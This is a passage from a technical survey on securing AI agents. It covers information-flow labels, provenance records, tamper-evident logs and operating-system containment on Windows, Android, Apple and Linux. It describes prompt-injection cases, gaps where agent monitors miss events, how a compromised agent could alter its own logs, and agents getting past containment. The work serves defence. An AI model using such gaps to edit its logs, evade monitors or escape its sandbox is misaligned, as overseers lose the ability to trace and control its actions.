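| Untrusted, public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted, private | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

The restrictions interfere only with tasks that mix untrusted and private data, like the calendar example, which made up more than half of the runs. Approvals allowed most of these tasks to be completed, with an average of 1.2 requests per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an agent that asked before every action it could not show to be safe. A command took between 0.4 and 1 second in Flowsh, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

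Labels still accumulate in Flowsh. If a command opens a file, Flowsh treats the whole file as read. If the command reads a private file at the end, everything it wrote earlier is labeled private too. All data from one website has the same label, so a trusted colleague's code on GitHub gets the same untrusted label as a stranger's comment.

### Authorised exceptions

Declassification is an authorised decision to make a secrecy label less strict, such as letting the organiser learn one free day from the calendar. Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, an authorised decision to treat some untrusted data as trusted.

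Prudentia uses endorsement to save the user's time. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a hostile eleventh item, it gets the same trust. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification, preferring to ask the user about each action, because whether someone may release private data depends heavily on the situation.

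*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signatures could inform these decisions, for example when an agent reads a service's signed documentation. A policy would still have to specify which signers to trust and for what.

Both kinds of exception rely on people reading what they approve. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users accept about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The test results above that include approvals assume the user never approves an attack. Fewer requests should help, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with Flowsh.

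### Answers with only a few options

A system can also limit how much information an answer carries. If the quarantined model has to choose one of *k* options, its answer carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three, which is too little to encode an instruction such as "forward the calendar to this address".

FIDES can include an answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can treat a yes or no from an untrusted email less strictly than a sentence from it. Suppose the user wants the assistant to add a calendar entry if any recent email proposes a meeting. The quarantined model returns "yes", which the planner reads. The quarantined model then puts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading its contents.

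The attacker can still choose the answer, for example by sending a false meeting request. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a careful policy would have to count the answers. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the results above don't show how well it works.

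### Estimating which inputs mattered

The venue's address came from the web page and did not depend on the calendar. If the system could establish that, it could leave the calendar's label off the notes. Several researchers have tried to estimate which inputs influence a model's output. RTBAS, a system from 2025, uses the model's attention and the judgement of a second model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests removing or changing an input to see whether the output changes, or tracing the influence through the model's internals.

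None of these estimates gives a guarantee. Suppose the calendar and an email both say that the user is at the dentist on Thursday. If the system removes only one of them, the assistant still says "Thursday". The test would therefore indicate that neither input mattered, although the answer reveals a private fact that came from them. Attention can also be misleading, and an attacker can write text designed to distort whichever measure the system uses.

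Costa and colleagues describe a safer approach by Siddiqui and colleagues. It estimates which inputs matter, then discards the first answer and generates a new one from those inputs alone. If the estimate is wrong, the new answer may be worse, but it can't quote a calendar that the system left out when generating it. Some information can still leak, because the system used all the inputs, including the private ones, to choose which to keep.

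### What labels cannot stop

A label describes where data came from, not whether it is true, so it can't show that an account number in an invoice is false. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that saves such an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday.

A system can prevent this by refusing to use untrusted data in a payment, but that also blocks the legitimate payment, because the real supplier's account number arrived in an untrusted invoice too. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, takes this strict approach and keeps labels on stored data between requests. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of completed tasks fell from 53% to 29% when they switched the label checks on, mainly because so many ordinary tasks use outside data. To pay the right person, somebody has to compare the account number with a source the attacker can't change, such as the supplier's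 earlier invoices.

Information can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose a plan says "if the user is away on Friday, check the airline's website, otherwise check the cinema's". Neither request contains any calendar data, but the airline can learn something about the user's calendar from the visit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's secrecy guarantee does not cover such leaks. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter guarantee would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

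A system can leak private data even when it refuses a request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to examine a CaMeL-like agent that reads private notes. An attacker who sees the details of a refused request may learn what is in the notes, while one who sees only which tool the system refused learns nothing. Error messages should therefore name the tool but omit its arguments.

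Agents that work by looking at a screen can also be tricked into clicking the wrong thing while following their plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to such agents, so that the planner writes its steps before it sees the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included closing cookie notices. The attack got past the researchers' extra checks when the advertisement also copied the structure of a real notice.

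Finally, the guarantees hold only if the initial labels are right. Kolluri and colleagues treat the user's request and tool descriptions as trusted, so their guarantees would not cover the WhatsApp theft, in which a tool's description contained the hostile instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise lists trust in the initial prompt as a gap, since users often paste in text that somebody else wrote. SPA has an optional mode in which the planner doesn't see the installed tools' descriptions. Instead, the planner describes the tools it needs and the system looks for installed ones that match, but the system often fails to find them.

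## How can a record be kept of what an AI system did to data?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise three files: a budget, meeting minutes, and a report emailed by a supplier. A month later somebody notices that the summary gives a wrong price. The user wants to know where the price came from and what else now contains it. A label such as "untrusted, private" could have stopped the summary from leaving the computer, but it doesn't show which files the summary came from or which documents people have since made from it.

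A provenance record stores the history of what an AI system did to data. The system needs a label at the moment it allows or refuses an action, whereas people can consult a provenance record later to answer questions, including ones nobody thought of in advance. The record also takes up far more space than a label.

### A graph of data, processes and people

Most provenance systems use PROV, a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, describe its three kinds of node. Entities are data, such as files and messages. Activities do things to entities, and in an operating system they are usually processes. Agents are the people or organisations on whose behalf the activities run. (A PROV agent can also be a program, but the word means whoever is responsible, whether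 or not a language model is involved.)

The graph for the summary has six nodes and five arrows:

| From | Relationship | To |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | was generated by | Assistant's process |
| Assistant's process | used | Budget |
| Assistant's process | used | Minutes |
| Assistant's process | used | Supplier's report |
| Assistant's process | was associated with | User |

The arrows point back in time. To find possible sources of the price, the user starts at the summary and follows the arrows to the process and then to the three files. To find everything that may contain material from the supplier's report, the user starts at the report and follows the arrows in reverse. If the assistant later revises the summary, the graph gets a new node for the new version, because otherwise a program that read a file and rewrote it would make the file its own ancestor.

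### Recording from inside the kernel

Drawing such graphs by hand soon becomes impractical. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a storage system that collects the history of each item automatically. Later systems also cover network messages, shared memory and the kernel itself, an approach researchers call whole-system provenance.

One of these is Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), which Bates, Tian and colleagues present in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*. LPM is built around more than 170 hooks, or points where the kernel pauses to run extra code. When a program opens the budget, the kernel first checks the file's permissions and consults any mandatory access control system, such as SELinux. It calls the provenance hook only after these checks, so the record contains only actions that the kernel has authorised.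 If LPM can't record an action, the kernel refuses it. This prevents gaps in the record, but it can also let a fault in the recorder stop ordinary programs.

Pasquier and colleagues' system, CamFlow, is easier to maintain because it mostly uses hooks that Linux already has for security modules. CamFlow changed nine existing kernel files, compared with 74 for LPM and 87 for PASS. The developers of LPM and PASS eventually gave up on keeping them working with new kernels.

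| System | Extra time to compile the Linux kernel | Extra time on a simulated mail server |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| LPM | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| CamFlow | 2% | 11% |

The PASS figures are those that Bates and colleagues quote. The three groups used different computers and kernels, so small differences between their results mean little. CamFlow's overhead was higher on some server software, reaching 22% for one Redis database operation.

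Storage is a bigger problem. LPM produced 3.7 gigabytes of raw records during a compilation that took about ten minutes. A machine that stayed this busy would produce about 520 gigabytes a day. Compression reduced the 3.7 gigabytes to 450 megabytes, but nobody could search the compressed records efficiently. CamFlow lets the administrator record only certain programs, files or users, and the right choice depends on what the administrator needs to find out. Tracing where the summary came from requires a record of everything that flowed into it, while tracing where it went requires a record of everything that flowed out.

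A system can also use a record to block an action. Bates and colleagues wrote a file-transfer program that searches a file's ancestors before sending it. One of their example rules blocks any file derived from both a list of birth dates and a list of social security numbers, even if someone has compressed it. The slowest search, for an item with 17,696 ancestors, took 21 milliseconds. New rules can also apply to older files, because their history is already recorded. Blocking files this way works well only if most of the recorded ancestors are real.

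### Why every output seems to depend on every input

The kernel can record that a process read two files and then wrote a third, but not what the process did in between. A dependency graph built from these records must therefore treat each output as dependent on everything the process has read so far. If a server handles *n* unrelated requests in turn, each with one input and one output, the graph contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible dependencies. For 1,000 requests, that is 500,500 possible dependencies, of which 1,000 are real.

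Lee, Zhang and Xu show how this complicates an investigation in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. In their example, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes, then downloaded and ran a malicious program linked from one of the emails. An administrator who later found the program could trace it to the browser, but the graph linked the browser to 225 network connections, any of which might have been the source. Timing didn't help, because the connection closest in time to when the browser saved the file was to Google.

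Lee and colleagues addressed this by dividing each process into smaller units. Long-running programs usually have a main loop that waits for an event, handles it and waits again, and all 94 programs they examined worked this way. Their tool, BEEP, finds the loops in a program's machine code, treats each pass as a separate unit, and records when one unit leaves data in memory for another. This reduced the graph from 354 arrows to 23 and identified the right email and website. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

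An inference process doesn't divide as neatly into units, because a model server typically groups requests to keep the GPU busy and computes the next token for all of them in one pass of its loop. A single unit can therefore contain text from many users. The server can solve this part of the problem by recording which tokens belong to which request, and CamFlow has an interface that lets programs add such details.

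As with labels, however, the system can't tell which of the three files in a single request's context window the model used for the price. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the local kernel records only that the assistant sent and received encrypted data. The graph can narrow the search to three files, but after that the user may do best to check each one for the wrong price.

### Joining the kernel's record to the agent's

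The semantic gap leaves both the kernel's record and the agent's own log incomplete. Since 2025 several groups have tried to combine the two.

AgentSight, from Zheng and colleagues, uses eBPF to copy the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text. It also uses eBPF to record system calls by the agent and every process it starts. To join the two streams, it looks for three things:

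- The process that acted descends from the agent.
- The action followed a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

In one test, a web page tricked a coding agent into sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model that read them concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

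Matching commands to processes by time and name can identify the wrong agent when two agents run similar commands at once. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, argue that this can be worse than leaving the agent unidentified. After an agent reports a command, their system spends up to three seconds searching for a matching process. It records a link only if it finds exactly one, and marks that link as inferred.

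This caution fails if the system misses the real process and finds one similar process instead. ExecWeave's portable version is prone to this because it takes snapshots at intervals. For processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds, which is easily long enough for an attacker to read a file, it detected 18 of 30 with snapshots every 20 milliseconds and none with snapshots every 500 milliseconds.

Agent-Warden (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to respond to events as they happen, so it doesn't depend on snapshots. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark to its child processes, to the files they write and to any process that later reads those files. In the researchers' test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program then read. A conventional tracing tool inside the agent did not track the data past the file, but Agent-Warden did.

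*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) instead extends PROV to cover AI agents. It treats prompts and replies as entities, each call to a model as an activity, and an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent. The developer adds a line of code to each tool and wraps the model in a recording function. The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a model helps choose the settings for each layer. A bad choice can affect every later layer, and the provenance graph lets researchers trace that choice back to the prompt and simulation results behind it. But a tool that the developer forgot to mark would be missing from the record.

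| System | Slowdown | How the researchers tested the links |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | 2.9% on average | Three case studies |
| ExecWeave, portable version | 62% to 409% | Artificial cases, some with the real process missing, and one real agent run |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2% to 3.5% | One scripted scenario, correct in all 120 runs |
| PROV-AGENT | Not part of the preliminary evaluation | One manufacturing workflow |

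The slowdowns are hard to compare. AgentSight's tests included coding tasks in which the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which hides the time that monitoring adds. Agent-Warden's workload created processes and files a thousand times in quick succession, so its low figure is more impressive. ExecWeave's worst result came from a job that took only 0.09 seconds without monitoring and 0.47 with it.

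There is much less evidence on accuracy. Agent-Warden's 120 successes show that it follows one known route reliably, but they don't measure how many false links it would create on an ordinary computer. It can create a false link when a marked child process finishes, because it then marks the parent process even if the parent ignores the child's output. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs dependency graphs from agents' existing logs, notes that the field has no benchmark with known correct answers for provenance quality.

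Finer records might help. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records the source of each argument in a tool call. If the assistant emails the summary, Agent-Sentry's graph can show that the address came from the minutes and the text from the summary, whereas a process-level graph links both to everything the process has read. Agent-Sentry treats an argument with no known source as hostile.

### The history of the model itself

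The wrong price could also come from the model, if someone had tampered with its training. Atlas, the 2025 proposal from Spoczynski and colleagues, would let a user trace a model back through each step that produced it:

1. Before a step such as fine-tuning, the software hashes the inputs, including the dataset and the original model, and checks them against their own signed records.
2. The step runs in a confidential virtual machine, which attests to the software it has loaded.
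3. When the step finishes, the software hashes the new model and signs a record of what happened. That record includes the hashes of the inputs' records, which links it to the steps before.
4. The record goes into a transparency log, which in the prototype is an extension of Sigstore's.

The researchers tested a prototype by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, a language model from 2018. The prototype added less than 8% to training time, mostly to create the records. Caching cut the time needed to check the records by up to half. Both models are far smaller than the hospital's 70-billion-weight model, and the researchers left training across many machines for future work. The prototype also relied on Intel's processor protections without full attestation of GPUs, where most large models train. Its security model did not cover physical attacks, so someone who stole an attestation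 key with a method like TEE.fail might be able to forge a record.

Even a genuine record shows only which data went into the model. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, Atlas would hash and sign them with the rest. If somebody later found them, the record would still be useful for identifying every model trained on that dataset.

### Content Credentials

Atlas stores its records in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which most people see as Content Credentials on images and videos. Spoczynski and colleagues note that C2PA began as a response to deepfakes and was first widely used in photography and journalism.

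A signed credential contains a hash of a picture and statements about it, such as which camera or AI model made it and how it was edited. The signature covers both the hash and the statements, so verification fails if anyone alters the picture or attaches the statements to a different one. The signature proves who made the statements but doesn't prove that they are true.

The credential is usually stored in the file's metadata, which screenshots don't copy and many websites remove. The picture then looks like one that never had a credential, so readers can't tell from a missing credential whether a picture is genuine. Some publishers add an invisible watermark that points to a copy of the credential in a database, but this works only if the watermark survives and the database still has the copy.

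### What can go wrong with a log

An agent that runs under the user's account can usually edit the user's files, including its own log. The agent's file checks may not prevent this. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, those checks run with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text.

Kashyap and colleagues note that eBPF programs are harder for a compromised agent to tamper with because they run inside the kernel. But another program then stores the records, and if it saves them where the agent can write, the agent can alter them. Wong and Chen acknowledge this weakness in their own system, which keeps a list of hashes beside the records they are meant to protect. Storing the records under a separate account is safer, and storing them on a separate machine is safer still, since an agent with administrator rights could switch off the monitor and edit anything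 stored locally.

Some events never reach the log. Agent-Warden doesn't record files that a program maps into its memory or operations through io_uring, a fast Linux interface for reading and writing. No local monitor can record what a remote tool does on its own server. An investigator therefore can't treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened. *Agent libOS* (2026) lists the evidence that a complete explanation needs and marks what is absent. It also never treats the record as permission for a new action.

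A complete log is a privacy risk because it contains prompts, passwords and the contents of private files. For a mail assistant, the log is effectively a second copy of the mailbox. ExecWeave's connections to agent frameworks leave out the text by default, which protects privacy but may also omit the hostile instruction an investigator is looking for.

People may also have a legal right to have their data deleted. A provenance graph can help by identifying the documents derived from that data, but according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), most provenance work on agents produces static logs without the links that deletion requires. The log itself may need deleting too, which is a problem if it is meant to be permanent. One solution is to encrypt each user's text with a separate key and put only a hash of the encrypted text in the permanent log. Destroying the key then makes the text unreadable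 without changing the log.

### Making changes to a log visible

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*( *h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by entry *i* )

Suppose an intruder wants to hide the fact that the assistant read the supplier's report, and changes entry 2 to say that it read the minutes. The hashes here are invented:

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
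|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant read the budget | 5a1c… | 5a1c… |
| 2 | Assistant read the supplier's report | 93e0… | d47b… |
| 3 | Assistant wrote the summary | 0bf6… | 71a8… |
| 4 | Assistant emailed the summary | c2d9… | 3e05… |

Every hash from entry 2 onwards is different. But the intruder can compute the new hashes and replace the old ones, so the chain is useful only if a copy of the latest hash is kept where the intruder can't reach it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture keeps its running hash in the computer's security chip for this reason. A company could instead send the latest hash to an outside party every minute. An intruder could then rewrite undetected only the entries added since the last copy. The copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the chain alone does not.

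A hash tree makes it easier to check a single entry. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes can prove that an entry belongs, whereas with a chain the checker must recompute every hash from that entry to the end. Atlas uses a hash tree. *Always-On Agents* also describes audit logs on blockchains, where many parties hold copies. These logs are useful when no single party is trusted to keep the record, but a company auditing its own agents can probably manage with one outside witness.

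None of this prevents a compromised agent from writing a false entry. Keeping the agent's log and the kernel's log in separate chains, written by separate programs, helps because investigators can compare the two. If the agent's log lists only three file summaries, but the kernel's log shows a connection to an unknown server a second later, an investigator at least has a discrepancy to start from.

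## What do today's operating systems enforce on AI agents?

If an agent runs under its user's account, even an accurate log may not show whether the agent or the user changed a file. In October 2025 Microsoft announced an experimental feature for Windows 11 that gives agents their own accounts. A year later it released a broader system in which developers list what an agent may use and the operating system enforces the list. Android, Apple's systems and Linux mostly rely on controls designed for ordinary programs.

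### Windows: an account and a desktop for the agent

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's apps. The agent runs under a separate standard account, so Windows can apply access control lists to it as it does to other users. It works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop, and has only limited access to what the user is doing on the user's desktop.

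According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, for all users of the computer at once. Agents can then request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning on the setting automatically gave agents read and write access to all six. In later preview builds, Windows asks the user, who can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who lets an agent sort photos also gives it access to any tax returns in Documents.

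Permanent access to six folders falls far short of the same document's principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Another of its principles is that Windows should be able to verify an agent's actions with a tamper-evident log.

In the calendar example, a separate account would stop the assistant from opening the calendar file unless the user had shared it. But a user who wants help with appointments will share it, and the stranger's email could then cause the same leak.

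### A policy outside the agent's control

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) replace the six folders with a list that the developer or an administrator writes. Microsoft released a preview in June 2026 and the full version on 7 October. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to read and write the website's files and run development tools. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to learn how the site works, but it should not change it.

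In the format of the June preview, and with invented paths, the main part of the policy might look like this:

```
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["C:/work/website"],
    "readonlyPaths":  ["C:/tools", "C:/server/config"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false }
}
```

If the agent edits the home page, Windows allows the change because the file is in a folder on the read-write list. If the agent then tries to change the server configuration to finish sooner, it can read that file, but Windows blocks the write regardless of the model's reason. The agent can't add the folder to the read-write list either, because the policy is outside the container. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that agents will be able to explain such a refusal, choose a safe alternative or, where the software supports it, ask the user or an administrator for access.

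The policy protects the configuration from changes but lets the agent read it, and configuration files often contain passwords. The contained tools can't send the passwords anywhere while outbound connections are blocked. But building a website often involves downloading packages, and a developer who opens the network for that also lets the tools send the passwords out. Limiting the agent to a few servers reduces this risk. The June preview could not yet filter connections by host on Windows, according to the project notes Microsoft published with the code, but the October announcement includes network destinations among the things a policy can define.

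Developers also choose whether to put a single tool, the code that the model writes, or the whole agent inside the container. If they contain only the commands, the runtime stays outside with the user's ordinary rights, and the policy doesn't cover any web tool built into it. A product can therefore support MXC while part of the agent runs outside the container. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw were among the products that supported MXC at release, while support in Anthropic's Claude Code was still to come. Antipov (2026) notes in *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки* that a product with MXC support does not necessarily use every available level of isolation.

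A developer who doesn't know what an agent needs can start in permissive mode, which allows actions that break the policy and records them. Learning mode blocks these actions and writes the attempts to a report, while enforcement mode only blocks them. A policy based on such a recording needs careful review, because the recording can include actions the agent took unnecessarily or because of a hostile web page.

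### How strong are the containers?

MXC applies a policy through several kinds of container. The table gives their status at the October release, as Antipov describes it.

| Container | How it separates the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Process container | Limits the files, network and screen functions that a process can use | Released |
| Session container | Gives the agent its own account, desktop, clipboard and input devices | Released, Windows 11 only |
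| WSL container | Runs Linux tools in a Linux environment inside Windows | Released |
| Micro-VM | Runs the work in a small virtual machine | Experimental |

The process container is the fastest and suits coding agents, which run many short commands. On Windows it uses AppContainer, an older mechanism for isolating apps. When a process in an AppContainer opens a file, Windows normally checks that both the user and the container have permission, so the process doesn't get all the user's rights. On macOS and Linux, MXC uses those systems' own tools.

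Session containers suit agents that operate programs through their windows. Two programs on one desktop can often read the same clipboard, and one may be able to send false keystrokes to the other or imitate its windows. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says a separate session mitigates these attacks. The agent still needs a channel to receive files from the user and return its work, and that channel can also carry hostile text.

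WSL containers became generally available about a week before MXC. Companies can disable them through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, or limit container image downloads to approved sources (Pogorelec, 2026, *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*).

There is little evidence yet on how well the released containers withstand attack. Microsoft warned in its June notes that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC configuration as a security boundary. It said it would fix the known problems before release. Pirch and colleagues published their study of four agents in May, before the preview, so the study doesn't show how many of the OpenClaw attacks MXC would have stopped.

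### Who does the log say acted?

In a session container, the agent has either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and Windows attributes everything in the session to that identity. An investigator can then tell whether the agent or the user deleted a file.

Actions are harder to attribute to a coding agent when it runs in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that Windows can tag an agent's processes and their tokens, the records it uses to identify a process and its rights. But it says only that Entra "will help" distinguish the agent's actions from a person's. At the October release, Microsoft had also promised but not yet delivered Intune policies for process containers, and controls that would let companies manage local agents through Agent 365, its agent management service.

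Even complete attribution only traces an action to the agent. If a stranger's email caused the agent to delete a file, the log would correctly show the agent's account but not the stranger. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read.

### Android: functions and screens

Android's app sandbox already keeps an agent app out of other apps' private files. AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025, gives assistants a controlled way to use those apps:

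1. A developer declares a function, such as "create a note", and describes the information it needs.
2. Android adds the description to an index that authorised assistants can search.
3. The assistant chooses a function and sends Android a request with the details filled in.
4. Android checks that the assistant has permission to run other apps' functions, then passes the request to the app.
5. The app runs the function in its own process and returns the result.

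The assistant receives the result without access to the rest of the app's data, and the app can identify which assistant made the request. When Google introduced the feature, Android gave the required permission only to privileged system apps, so Google and the phone makers largely decided which assistants could use it. Android checks which assistant is making a request but doesn't check the reason for it. An authorised assistant that had read the stranger's email could ask a calendar app for next week's appointments, and the request would look the same as one the user wanted.

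Many apps don't offer suitable functions, so Google has also developed agents that operate the screen. In a beta that began in early 2026, Gemini could use selected apps, such as those for ordering food or booking a ride, in a virtual window on some phones. The user could watch or stop it, and Google designed it to ask before sensitive steps such as a purchase. The virtual window limits the agent to those apps, but the agent can press any button in them that the user can.

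Accessibility services offer an older and much broader way to control an Android phone. Google designed them for people with disabilities, but once a user enables one, it can read and operate the screens of most other apps. Since Android 14, developers have been able to hide sensitive parts of a screen from services that don't declare themselves accessibility tools, but this protects only the apps whose developers use it.

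### Apple: intents and privacy permissions

App Intents, Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions, lets developers offer actions that Siri, Spotlight and the Shortcuts app can run. Each action runs in the developer's app or an extension of it, with the permissions the user has given that app. The developer can require the user to unlock the device first, or to confirm the action before it takes effect.

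Confirmation works best when the action is narrow, because a prompt like "Send €40 to Anna" gives the user something definite to check, unlike "continue with the task". The developer has to decide which actions need confirmation, and a series of harmless-looking actions can still have a harmful result.

Apple also requires apps to get the user's permission before accessing their calendar, contacts, photos or location. On a Mac, these permissions also cover folders such as Documents and Desktop. Recording the screen and controlling other apps require separate permissions, and an agent that works by reading the screen and clicking needs both. With both, it can do most of what the user can. For example, it can read a calendar it has no permission to open if the calendar is on the screen.

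macOS usually treats a command's requests as coming from the app that started it, so a coding agent running in Terminal can use the permissions that the user gave Terminal. If the user once gave Terminal access to the whole disk for a backup script, the agent gets that access too.

Developers can restrict such an agent with Seatbelt, the mechanism behind Apple's own app sandbox. MXC uses Seatbelt on the Mac. But Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command that applies a custom Seatbelt policy. Apple advises developers against using the command and might remove it, which makes it awkward to rely on for a product's security.

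### Linux: strong parts, no standard policy

Linux has no standard permission system for agents. The kernel provides separate mechanisms, and whoever builds or starts the agent has to combine them.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, processes and network connections exist from a program's point of view | Protect against flaws in the kernel, which all programs share |
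| seccomp | Which system calls a program can make, and with what simple arguments | Check a file's name, because the call contains only the name's address in memory |
| Landlock | Which directories and network ports a program can use | Distinguish between websites that use the same port |

A developer could contain the website agent with Bubblewrap, a tool that builds sandboxes from namespaces. The agent could access only the website's folder, which it could read and write, and the tools and server configuration, which it could read but not change. It couldn't open the user's mail because the mail folder wouldn't exist inside the sandbox.

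Restricting network access takes more work because nearly all websites use port 443, so a Landlock rule that allows this port allows nearly the whole web. Developers can instead put the agent in a network namespace with no outside connection and give it a channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests. Unlike the Landlock rule, the proxy can check the name of the requested server.

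Landlock's main advantage is that a program can use it without administrator rights. An agent's runtime can restrict itself before it reads any untrusted text, and neither it nor the programs it starts can remove the restriction later. seccomp reduces the number of kernel functions an attacker can reach. Neither mechanism protects an agent unless somebody sets it up, and OpenClaw did not enable either by default when Pirch and colleagues tested it.

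### Comparing the four

| | Windows | Android | Apple | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the policy | The developer or an administrator in MXC, the user in the agent workspace | Google, the phone maker and the user | The user, and the developer of each intent | Whoever builds or starts the agent |
| What the system isolates | A process, a session or a Linux environment | Each app | Each app on an iPhone, sandboxed apps on a Mac | Whatever the developer puts in a sandbox |
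| Whose name goes with an action | The agent's in a session container, otherwise usually the user's, with optional tags | The assistant's for AppFunctions | Usually that of the app responsible for the request | That of the account that started the agent |
| Does it track data after the agent has read it? | No | No | No | Not in normal use |

Some operating systems can track where data came from or restrict where it goes, but only coarsely. Companies can stop documents from moving between work and personal apps on phones. Windows marks many downloaded files as coming from the internet, but if an agent summarizes one of those files, the summary normally lacks the mark. Linux administrators can use SELinux to enforce secrecy levels, but an agent that has read both public and secret files is still one process with one label. None of these controls records the source of each sentence in a model's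 context. Some research systems, such as Flowsh, and several proposed kernels try to fill this gap.

Until a system can track data through an agent, the safest option is to limit which abilities the agent combines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, discusses the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has only two of these, a stranger can't use it to steal private data in the usual way.

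All four systems can withhold at least one of the three. An agent could read all the user's files without a network connection, or browse the web without access to the files. But the calendar assistant needs all three to book a restaurant for a free evening. Even an agent without web access usually sends its context to a model provider, so "no external communication" then means "none except with the provider", and the user has to trust the provider with the data.

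### Approval fatigue

For tasks that need all three abilities, today's products often ask the user to approve risky actions. This depends on the user reading each request. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approvals without thinking, which creates an illusion of oversight. Microsoft makes the same criticism in an article on information-flow control, writing that human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and takes away the agent's autonomy.

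The most specific evidence comes from Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, for which Kim and colleagues cite a 93% acceptance rate. That rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would accept 99.9% of them. To measure attention, researchers would have to include some harmful requests and count how often users refuse them.

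Anthropic responded by letting the agent act freely within fixed limits. Its sandbox for Claude Code uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on the Mac to restrict file access, and sends network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. In October 2025 the company reported that the sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. This figure measures convenience, and it is only a guess that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

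Microsoft took a similar approach with Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep online services running. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, writes that human review limited the agent's autonomy, while permanent credentials increased the risk. Microsoft tried to balance autonomy and risk by moving control from the model to the runtime.

These designs prompt the user only for actions that cross a boundary, so they don't prevent harmful actions inside it. For example, an agent with permission to write to the whole website folder can delete every page without asking.

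### Will containment hold against more capable models?

Most of the attacks in earlier sections tricked an agent into misusing its legitimate access. A capable agent might also look for flaws in its container. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face showed that agents under evaluation can get past restrictions meant to contain them.

An agent's surroundings determine how many routes it can try. A company network has many computers and services that must accept connections from one another, and each is a possible way in. An agent running in a process that has no network access and can read only two folders has far fewer options.

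The incident is better evidence of incomplete mediation, a failure to check every access as Anderson required in 1972, than of the futility of containing capable models. If an agent finds an unchecked route, the remedy is to close it or check it. The four-agent study also found that sandboxes mostly worked where they applied.

A system can check every request and still have a flaw in the code that does the checking. Anderson also required that code to be small enough to verify, and the Windows and Linux kernels are far too large for that. A process in an AppContainer or a Bubblewrap sandbox makes its system calls to the same kernel that protects everything else on the machine. A model that can discover new flaws in hardened software may be able to find one in that kernel and use it to bypass the restrictions in the policy file.

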